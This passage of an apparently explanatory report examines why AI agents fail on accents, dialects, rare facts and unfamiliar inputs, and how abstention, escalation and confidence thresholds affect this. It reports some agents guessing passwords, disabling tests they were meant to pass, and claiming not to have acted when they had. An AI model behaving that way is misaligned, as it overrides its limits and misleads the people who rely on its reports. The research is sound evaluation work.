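Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine models. Wav2Vec2, which has the oldest design, made 15 more errors per hundred words for Black speakers than for white speakers, while Qwen3 made fewer than six more. But the relative gap was larger on Qwen3, where the error rate for Black speakers was three times the rate for white speakers, compared with 1.6 times on Wav2Vec2.

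An agent often needs every word in a sentence to be correct. If errors were independent, Qwen3 would get about 75% of ten-word sentences entirely right for white speakers and 41% for Black speakers. Wav2Vec2, the older system, would get less than 5% right for either group, too few to be much use to anyone. Real errors cluster, so these figures are rough, but they show how the gap in usable sentences can grow while the gap in word errors shrinks.

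Whisper-large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than Whisper-small, even though it has about six times as many parameters, because it added words nobody had said. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The second sentence is fluent, so an agent that sees only the transcript has no reason to doubt it.

Background noise can also widen a gap between accents that was small in quiet conditions. With moderate noise, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones.

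All the speakers in the first set of recordings read the same sentences, so the comparison by ethnicity leaves out dialect grammar. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five older or smaller systems on real conversation. All five made more errors where speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "she at work". Simplifying a consonant cluster, as in "tes" for "test", had a much smaller effect on the overall error rate, and the two features together added no more errors than their separate effects would predict. Training a recognizer on more accents may therefore not be enough if it still works best on standard grammar.

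Training speech recognition models on more recordings of the relevant kind of speech can greatly reduce errors. *TRIDENT* cites tests on Jamaican Patois in which Whisper Large had an 89% error rate, while a smaller Whisper model had a 30% error rate after training on Patois.

### Voice agents

*MTVA-Bench* (2026) describes the usual voice agent in production as a cascade, in which one model transcribes the caller, a language model decides what to do, and another model speaks the reply. A speech-to-speech model instead processes the audio directly. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on simulated calls about flights, human resources and IT support.

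When the caller had a French accent, the task completion rate of the seven cascades fell by 10 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 17 points. Adding coffee-shop noise to the accent increased the average drop to 19 points. The three speech-to-speech models showed no significant loss of accuracy from the accent.

Names and codes seem to be a large part of the problem. Cascades that correctly transcribed less than 70% of key details completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the rest. The comparison covers only seven cascades, and those with better transcription may also have had better language models. The link is still plausible, because one wrong character in a confirmation code barely changes the word error rate but stops the agent from finding the booking.

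Accents still affect speech-to-speech models, though. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench's simulated shop to phone calls and tested three such models. The table shows the share of the shop's 114 tasks that each model failed.

| Provider | American accent | Varied accents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 55% | 56% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 40% |
| xAI | 52% | 70% |

Accents hardly affected Google's agent, but OpenAI's agent still worked better for callers with accents. A company that chose the agent least affected by accents would have given all its callers worse service.

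Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, but only Ray and colleagues found a clear drop in performance. They used several accents instead of one, and their callers often had to give names, email addresses and order numbers. Agents sometimes got these wrong even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter, and then couldn't verify the caller's identity or do anything else. Some of the difference between providers is random variation. For example, adding interruptions to the calls appeared to raise xAI's score by four points.

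Voice agents have improved since those tests. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best overall score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra doesn't break down the newer models' results by accent, so it's unclear whether callers with accents benefited as much as everyone else.

### People typing in their own dialect

The best evidence on text agents comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which asked people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks by chatting with an agent that ran on GPT-4o. Each person did four of 18 tasks taken from τ-bench, such as swapping a water bottle for a larger one.

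The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of the speakers of African American English were in that age group.

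Most of the extra errors involved wrong values. The agent chose the right action but gave it the wrong values in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of standard English. It left out a required action in 23.0% of tasks for the first group and 18.5% for the second.

Dialect may not explain the whole 11-point gap, because the two groups also differed in race and people don't always follow a test's instructions. When the researchers reviewed 45 failed conversations with human participants, they blamed the user alone for 62% and the agent alone for 24.5%. A value scored as wrong might sometimes be exactly what the participant asked for. The agent also used a model from May 2024, so the study is weak evidence about current agents.

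Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, compared with 49.2% for Americans of the same age who spoke standard English. Those differences weren't statistically significant.

### The same request in different English

Another way to isolate the effect of language is to reword a request and change nothing else. Chen and colleagues did this with three tests: questions about old emails, conversations in which an agent uses software tools, and office tasks involving email. A program applied the grammar of four varieties of English, and a language model wrote versions in other styles. The table shows how each version changed GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate, in percentage points.

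| Version of the request | Email questions | Tool conversations | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
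| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |

When an agent rarely fails, a rise of a few percentage points can be a large relative increase in its failure rate. Indian English raised the failure rate on the email questions from 7.3% to 11.3%, an increase of about half. Singapore English raised it on the office tasks from 9.3% to 16.3%.

The ungrammatical version has errors a learner might make, such as missing articles and wrong tenses, so it is the closest to a second-language speaker's English. None of the versions mixed two languages.

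The results for tool conversations are imprecise because there were only 50 conversations. The true loss for Indian English could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. The ranking of the dialects also changed between models. In those conversations, Black South African English had no effect on Terra's score but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 18 points.

Indirect requests, in which the customer hints at what she wants, hurt agents' performance more than any dialect on two of the three tests. Formal requests hurt it almost as much. With formal wording, the agent made no tool call on 12.2% of the office tasks, up from 0.4%. Both styles mostly made agents leave work undone, and neither significantly increased wrong actions. Someone who learned English from textbooks, or who finds direct requests rude, might therefore have trouble with an agent even if her grammar is perfect.

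**Newer and stronger models.** Terra was the best of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested, but dialects affected it most often. They significantly lowered its performance in six of eight comparisons, against four for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Kimi K2.6. As with the voice agents, the less sensitive model wasn't necessarily the better choice, because Terra still succeeded in 38% of tool conversations in Indian English, compared with roughly 33% for Kimi.

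Older question-answering tests also mostly show lower scores on dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that rewriting questions in Singaporean or African American English lowered the accuracy of mostly small models by 5 to 16 points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. Those figures exaggerate the effect because they cover only questions that the models had got right in standard English. Any rewording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and this selection leaves out wrong answers that became right. *EnDive* (2025) also found mostly lower scores on dialects, but GPT-4o mini did better in Indian English on one set of maths problems, solving 92.1% compared with 88.9% in standard English.

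These results don't support the claim that newer models have closed the gap for dialects. A newer model may well work better for every group and still work noticeably worse for some groups than for others.

### Typos and casual typing

Typos seem to be a smaller problem, although the evidence is indirect because Chen and colleagues didn't test them separately. The closest they came was a casual version with shorthand, loose punctuation and no capital letters, which caused no significant loss on any of the three tests. For the tool conversations, the data are still consistent with a loss of up to about 13 points.

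Models cope with misspelled words, probably because the rest of the sentence usually shows what the writer meant. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, includes requests such as "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'". A model checks that each misspelled request still calls for the same action as the original.

That check makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the typos most likely to hurt a customer. If the customer swaps two digits in an order number, nothing else in the sentence reveals the mistake, and the agent may open a stranger's order. Even a better language model can't recover the right number from the message alone, so the shop has to compare the number with the customer's account.

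### Artificial dialects and accents

Most of these experiments use English that nobody spoke or wrote. Chen and colleagues used a program that applied dialect features as densely as the documented patterns allow, which they call a deliberate worst case. Many real speakers use only some of these features, or write closer to standard English when they contact a company. But grammar rules can miss local vocabulary and ways of making a request, so the test may be too easy in other respects.

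A language model used to write test questions in a dialect can get the dialect wrong. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) used a model to convert 2,850 questions into African American English by following 13 rules, but *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even strong models such as Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify and produce dialects. The same weakness can affect models that check the rewrites. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to reject rewrites that changed the meaning of a request, but a model that misreads a dialect could reject good examples or accept garbled ones.

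The accents in *EVA-Bench* and *τ-Voice* came from synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative and not definitive for that reason.

Testing with simulated customers can also hide the gap. Seshadri and colleagues compared how often the agent succeeded with real people and with customers played by GPT-4o, at each level of task difficulty. The two rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English, the group for whom the agent failed most often.

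## Does training on broad data remove the long tail or hide it?

Training on broad data removes much of the long tail when the rare cases are public knowledge, such as an obscure product or a foreign consumer law. It can't remove rare cases that exist only inside one company. It also leaves fewer failures for a reviewer to find, so a company can wrongly conclude that none remain.

Optimists point out that rarity is relative. A return request in rhyming verse is rare for the shop, but not for a model trained on much of the written record. The training data probably also covered Portuguese warranty law, Orthodox Christmas and the voltage of coffee grinders. On this view, most of a company's long tail is common in the model's training data.

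Sceptics reply that the model has a long tail too. It does worse on whatever rarely appeared in its training data, but it writes about those things just as fluently, so readers may not notice the mistakes.

### Rare facts

Early evidence for the sceptics came from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and his birthplace, Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

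To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured how well people answered questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, which suggests that training on those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

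Larger models didn't seem to solve the problem of rare questions. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions and ranked them by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did better, but by their trend line BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions.

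That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it fill in the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without the article, two of them reversed (asking which band first played at a given club, instead of where the band first played). A fact counted as known only if the model got each question right more than half the time.

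GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Recall still depended on popularity, as these results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, helped most with rare facts and narrowed the gap in error rates between rare and popular facts from 21 points to 12.5. But the ratio of the two error rates rose from 2.4 to about 4. This ratio determines whether rare cases cause most of the failures, so a model can improve most on rare facts and still have a larger share of its errors there.

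Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found much worse results in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, a study of Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models about 791,060 facts in both Arabic and English. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown, meaning the model was right in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, every model was missing at least 58%. With reasoning, the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B reliably knew in Arabic rose only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

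The two studies used different facts and models. Aijaz and colleagues didn't test the strongest proprietary models, which may know many more of these facts. They argue that the models they tested lack the facts rather than just struggling to recall them, because the models almost never produced the right answer in eight attempts. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might fail every ordinary question and still pass Calderon and colleagues' storage test, which supplies the surrounding article. The customer gets a wrong answer either way, but reasoning can recover a stored fact, while somebody has to supply a missing one.

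Looking the fact up avoids both problems. When Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs from a keyword search to each question, their models no longer did worse on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that a small model with search beat GPT-3 without it on questions about the least popular subjects. But search sometimes made GPT-3 worse on popular subjects because the retrieved text was misleading. An agent with a search tool may also fail to use it when it already has a plausible answer.

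### Rare tasks, answers and images

A shop's agent spends more time applying rules to records than recalling trivia. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether frequency matters even when a task has one correct answer and needs no outside knowledge. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

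GPT-4 also did worse on uncommon versions of a task. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It did well at decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, which is common online, but badly at one that shifts them by 12. In one case, the correct output was a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 wrote, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That sentence is fluent English, with no sign that the decoding failed.

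Reasoning models closed much of this gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. The model correctly made acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On a harder version of a sorting task, it did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order, a difference that hadn't appeared on the easy version.

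Newer models probably do much better on these puzzles, and an agent can write a few lines of code to decode a cipher. But the sorting result is still a useful warning that the shop can't conclude rarity won't matter on a hard task just because an agent scores nearly 100% on both common and rare versions of an easy one.

Rare words still made some models less accurate in 2026. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests how base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, handle grammar with common and rare words. On one test of passive sentences, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91% with common words to 76% with rare ones. Some other tests showed no drop on a different measure.

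The shop's agent may also have to look at photographs of damaged goods. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its training examples. On 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, recognition models scored up to 20 points lower than on a standard test, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

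*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on unusual concepts. Every model recognised fewer than 60% of the images in the harder set, though the average rose from 48.4% for models from 2022 to 52.4% for models from 2025. The harder set consists of images that an older model matched poorly to their labels, which partly explains the low scores. The tested models match pictures to captions and aren't chat assistants, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

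### Mobileye's argument that learning slows down in the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), published by the self-driving technology company Mobileye, gives a mathematical argument for why collecting more data may help so slowly. Mobileye has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), promotes Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for finding rare failures and concentrating training on them. The post contrasts this approach with the "scaling hypothesis", the view that enough data and computing power will teach a model to drive.

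The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose a rare kind of example makes up a share p of the training data. After T examples, the model has seen it about p × T times, and each one moves the model's parameters in the right direction.
2. Common examples move the parameters too. Many have several right answers, such as changing lanes or staying put, but the data records only the one that the driver chose. The resulting movements are random. They partly cancel out, but what is left grows in proportion to √T.
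3. The model learns the rare kind only once p × T is large compared with √T, so T has to grow in proportion to 1/p². A kind that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.
4. Suppose the share of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k^b, where b is greater than 1. To learn the k most common kinds, the model needs T proportional to k^(2b). The kinds it hasn't learned make up a share proportional to k^(1−b). Putting these together, the error falls in proportion to T^(−(b−1)/(2b)).

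The tail is heavier when b is closer to 1, and the error then falls more slowly.

| b | Error falls as data to the power | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 | 8 times as much |
| 2 | −0.25 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | −0.17 | 64 times |
| 1.25 | −0.10 | 1,024 times |

The imaginary shop's version of Zipf's law has b = 1, which the formula doesn't cover. With an unlimited number of kinds, the shares would add up to infinity.

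Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove this for a very simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, adjusting its parameters after each example. Nine-tenths of the examples belong to one common type, which has two equally likely right answers. The rest follow the Zipf pattern, and each rare example has its own answer, which the model has to learn separately.

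That last assumption is the hardest to accept when applied to language models. A model that has learned to refund a purchase to two cards can probably manage three. If many rare cases follow from the same few rules, error could fall much faster than the formula predicts. The predicted slowness also depends on noise from common examples. A learner that memorised every kind the first time it appeared would need only 32 times the data to halve its error at b = 1.25. The two researchers conjecture that deep networks would do worse than their simple one, but they don't prove it. Their argument plausibly explains how learning could become very slow, but it doesn't predict any particular agent's error rate.

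A company can also add a rule without retraining the agent. If the agent doesn't know that opened headphones can't be returned, someone can add that to its instructions.

### Public and private rarities

More public data can help a model handle rare things that are publicly documented, such as an unusual dialect or a discontinued lamp, but not facts known only within a business. At the shop, "R7" might be an internal code for returned goods that staff mustn't resell. One wholesale customer might have 60 days to return things because a manager promised it in 2019. Staff might always waive the return fee on orders from one warehouse because it keeps sending the wrong size. Unless somebody published these facts, they won't be in a model's training data, no matter how much text it includes.

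Private rules are probably most dangerous when they resemble common public ones. In the *AGIBenchmark* task described earlier, the return window was 45 days, not 30. If most shops in the training data allow 30 days, a model may assume this one does too, and its wrong answer will sound normal to the customer and perhaps to a reviewer. By contrast, an agent that sees the code R7 might at least notice that it doesn't know what the code means.

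*Mind the Data Gap* (Kayali and Tatbul, 2024) found that methods based on language models did seriously worse on real company data than public benchmarks had suggested. Performance became comparable once the methods took account of how the company organised its data, including its hierarchy of categories. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), a test of six leading models by staff at the software company Atlassian, also found "critical gaps in handling enterprise-specific content". Newer models may use company documents better, but they still need access to them.

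A large company can train a model on its own material. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Google did this with Gemini for its engineers, and how it checked whether the customised model had lost any general abilities. Most companies with agents use off-the-shelf models, so they have to put private rules in the instructions or in documents that the agent can search. Neither method helps with the warehouse rule until somebody writes it down. A pilot can reveal such rules if the shop asks its staff why they overruled the agent.

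A company usually can't check what a model was trained on, but it can check how much related material is public. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) takes this approach to programming, using languages with 340 to over 60,000 times fewer GitHub repositories than Python. The shop could search the web for its own codes and policy terms. If a search finds nothing, the shop should assume that the model doesn't know the term. If a search finds a different meaning, the agent may confidently use that meaning instead of the shop's.

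### Why are a better agent's failures harder to find?

Suppose someone at the shop reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a week. She notices 90% of the failures and mistakenly flags 1% of the conversations that went well.

| Failure rate | Failures in a month of 50,000 requests | Chance that a week's 100 conversations contain none | Share of flagged conversations that really failed |
|---|---|---|---|
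| 5% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 61% | 31% |
| 0.05% | 25 | 95% | 4% |

At a 5% failure rate, she reads about five failures a week and can soon group them by cause. When the rate drops to 0.05%, she reads one every 20 weeks, and nearly everything she flags is a false alarm. The agent is far better, failing 25 customers a month instead of 2,500, but she can now learn very little from her weekly check about which customers those are.

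Her 90% detection rate would probably drop as well. The shop fixes the failures people notice, so the ones that remain are more likely to look like good work. An answer can also be true but incomplete, and a reviewer who only checks whether each statement is true won't catch what is missing. The three strongest models in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) almost always recalled at least one verified answer to a question about an obscure fact. Recalling all of the answers was much harder, and even the best of the largest open models did so only 52% of the time.

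In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) saw a similar pattern when they prompted 20 models to list every fact they could about a subject. The reference documents supported 84% of GPT-5.4's statements, but those statements covered only 26% of the reference facts.

Using a second model as the reviewer may not help much with obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues found that when one model didn't know a fact, a model from a different family also didn't know it 76% to 99% of the time. Some overlap was inevitable because every model was missing most of the facts. The reviewing model also won't know a private rule unless the shop gives it the rule.

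A low average failure rate can also hide a failure that happens every time a particular rare case comes up. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a car that always misjudges a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. The situation is so rare that the car's average time between failures may still look acceptable. Similarly, all 25 of the shop's monthly failures could be returns marked R7, which the agent puts back on sale every time. Reading records at random would turn up one about every 20 weeks, while searching the month's records for "R7" would find all 25.

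## What do agents do when an input is unfamiliar?

Agents often carry on with the task, even after a tool returns clear evidence that something is wrong. The better outcome is graceful degradation, in which an agent that can't handle an input does less, asks, or hands the case to a person, without causing harm.

Suppose a customer returns a lamp to the imaginary shop. The agent issues the refund, and the payment system replies with a message the agent has never seen, "account closed, funds held". Graceful degradation then takes three steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

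1. It has to notice that the case is unusual. It fails if it treats the message as another way of saying "processing" and tells the customer that her money is on its way.
2. It has to stop before doing anything irreversible. It fails if it sends the money to another account on file, which turns out to belong to her former employer.
3. It has to ask, do less or escalate. It could ask her for new account details, or record the return and leave the refund pending. Escalation means handing the case to a person, as robotaxi companies do with remote assistants. The agent fails if it promises that a colleague will call but never creates a ticket.

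A failure at the first step is usually a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error and looks like success.

### Seeing a problem and acting anyway

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or two contradictory records, and the agent should abstain, either by declining or by asking for clarification. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing scores at most 25%.

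| Model | Request lacks a detail | No suitable tool | A tool fails | Evidence conflicts | All eight kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 80.0% | 66.3% | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 75.4% | 76.1% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of 17 models | 51% | 67% | 56% | 28% | 46% |

Models did best on requests their tools couldn't fulfil, such as a customer asking a returns agent to rewire her lamp. They did worst when two pieces of evidence disagreed, perhaps because the agent then seems to have everything it needs. If one record gives the lamp's arrival date as 3 April and another gives 13 April, the agent can pick either date and finish the job.

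On some tasks, the problem became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned evidence of the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Agents were no more likely to decline tasks that would change records than tasks that only called for a report. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents acted and then told the user that they hadn't.

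On average, models did the right thing on 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should decline. An agent's success on ordinary tasks is therefore poor evidence that it will decline the tasks it should. The scores don't predict a failure rate for a real shop, because half of the test tasks contain a problem and far fewer of a shop's requests would.

### Asking for what is missing

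An agent can also notice a gap and ask the wrong question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or made unclear. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%.

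GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks and guessed the rest. Gemini asked about 59%, nearly as many as Claude, but only 36% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% of Claude's. A customer will put up with one question about which account to use, but probably not with two irrelevant questions as well.

The gaps in the study were chosen so that an agent couldn't fill them by searching or guessing, and each task required filling all of its gaps, so the drop in solved tasks is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work. Many gaps appeared only after the agent had started. When Claude saw only the task description, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A quick check of each request before the agent begins would therefore miss many of them.

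### Giving up in time

Sometimes no question will help and the agent needs to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put obstacles in front of coding agents, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. They marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help. Agents reached that point in 98.6% of the runs with an obstacle, typically within the first ten steps. Even so, about a third of the runs continued until they hit a limit, usually 80 steps. A few agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

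Adding an "escalate to human" tool, with instructions for when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share that included an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool barely helped one smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely called it. Agents with the tool also escalated a few problems that a retry would have fixed.

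The handover tickets almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. If the shop's agent escalates the lamp case without saying whether it has already tried a second account, the person who takes over may pay the customer twice.

### Does reasoning training help?

One might expect a reasoning model to notice when something is missing. It often does notice, and then answers anyway.

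*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the owner states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They expressed more doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. Larger models were hardly better than small ones, but an instruction describing when to abstain helped somewhat. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers.

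Those models are old now, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) found much the same in six newer or comparable families of open models. The models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Retraining four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter, with no loss of ability on questions that had answers.

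The damage seems to come from what the training rewards. If only a correct final answer earns points, a guess is always worth making. Rewarding "I don't know" can instead teach a model to stop trying. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.8, a model that is right 70% of the time scores higher by never trying. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that small models roughly followed this comparison in training, although some improved fast enough to keep trying even when trying initially scored slightly lower on average.

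Newer versions of the large commercial models have become better at abstaining in some families and worse in others. Liu and colleagues found that abstention improved by 13 percentage points across generations of Claude and 22 across generations of Gemini, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them. A company that upgrades its agent's model should therefore test both task completion and abstention.

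### Selective answering

The shop can set a rule for when the agent hands over a case, instead of leaving each decision to the agent's judgment. In selective answering, the agent gives each result a confidence score, keeps the case if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise hands it over. Two numbers describe a threshold: the share of cases the agent keeps, often called coverage, and the error rate among those cases.

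Suppose the shop tries this on 1,000 refund requests, of which the agent would get 50 wrong.

| Confidence needed | Cases the agent keeps | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases handed over | Handed over needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 27 | 3% | 100 | 77 |
| 90% | 700 | 14 | 2% | 300 | 264 |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 1% | 600 | 554 |

The first 100 handovers prevent 23 errors, assuming staff get those cases right. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 300 handovers and prevents only ten more errors. If a person needs five minutes per case, preventing each of those ten takes two and a half hours of staff time. That is worth doing for a wholesale order but not for a $20 refund, so it makes sense to use different thresholds for different amounts.

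The method works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. That may not hold for the inputs the shop is most worried about. An agent that has no information about the wholesale customer's 60-day return window, for example, has no basis for giving its wrong answer a low score. The 3% error rate in the table could consist of 9 errors in 880 familiar cases and 18 errors in 20 cases like this one.

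The shop also chooses its confidence threshold using requests it has already seen, so nobody has checked whether the scores are reliable for new kinds of request. Rules that don't depend on confidence, such as sending every wholesale refund to a person, can help.

### Setting the threshold from a pilot

Even on familiar work, stated confidence is a fairly weak guide to whether an answer is correct. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Depending on the system, correct answers had higher confidence than incorrect ones in 56% to 71% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones in those cases.

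This affects how much work remains for people. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

reliability = share kept × accuracy on kept cases + share handed over × reviewers' accuracy

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. The researchers assumed human reviewers would be right 90% of the time and set a target of 76% for the combined system. Sonnet met it with 29.6% of cases going to a person, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, about a third more. With Sonnet, the combined reliability was 0.704 × 84% + 0.296 × 90%, or roughly 86%. No threshold could have raised it above 90%, because the reviewers were assumed to be wrong 10% of the time.

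Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Of the thresholds chosen to only just meet the target on the first half, 46% passed a strict statistical test on the second. Aiming five points above the target raised that to 95%. A shop that picks its threshold from a pilot should leave a similar margin and hold back some cases to check it.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) covers systems in which one model drafts an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a limit, and then a person takes over.

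1. Run the system on pilot tasks with thresholds picked at random, and have experts judge the answers it would have released.
2. For each combination of threshold and number of attempts, test whether the experts found few enough errors to rule out an error rate above the company's limit. The test gets stricter as the number of combinations grows, because one of them could pass by luck.
3. Of the combinations that pass, use the one that releases the most answers.

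On questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

Cho and Sun also show that a higher threshold doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A strict threshold might reject a correct first draft that scored 0.8 and accept a wrong third draft that scored 0.95.

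Their guarantee holds only while production resembles the pilot and the system stays the same, so a new loyalty credit or a new model would break it. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate, so an agent could still fail on every case of one rare kind.

### The cost of handing over too often or too late

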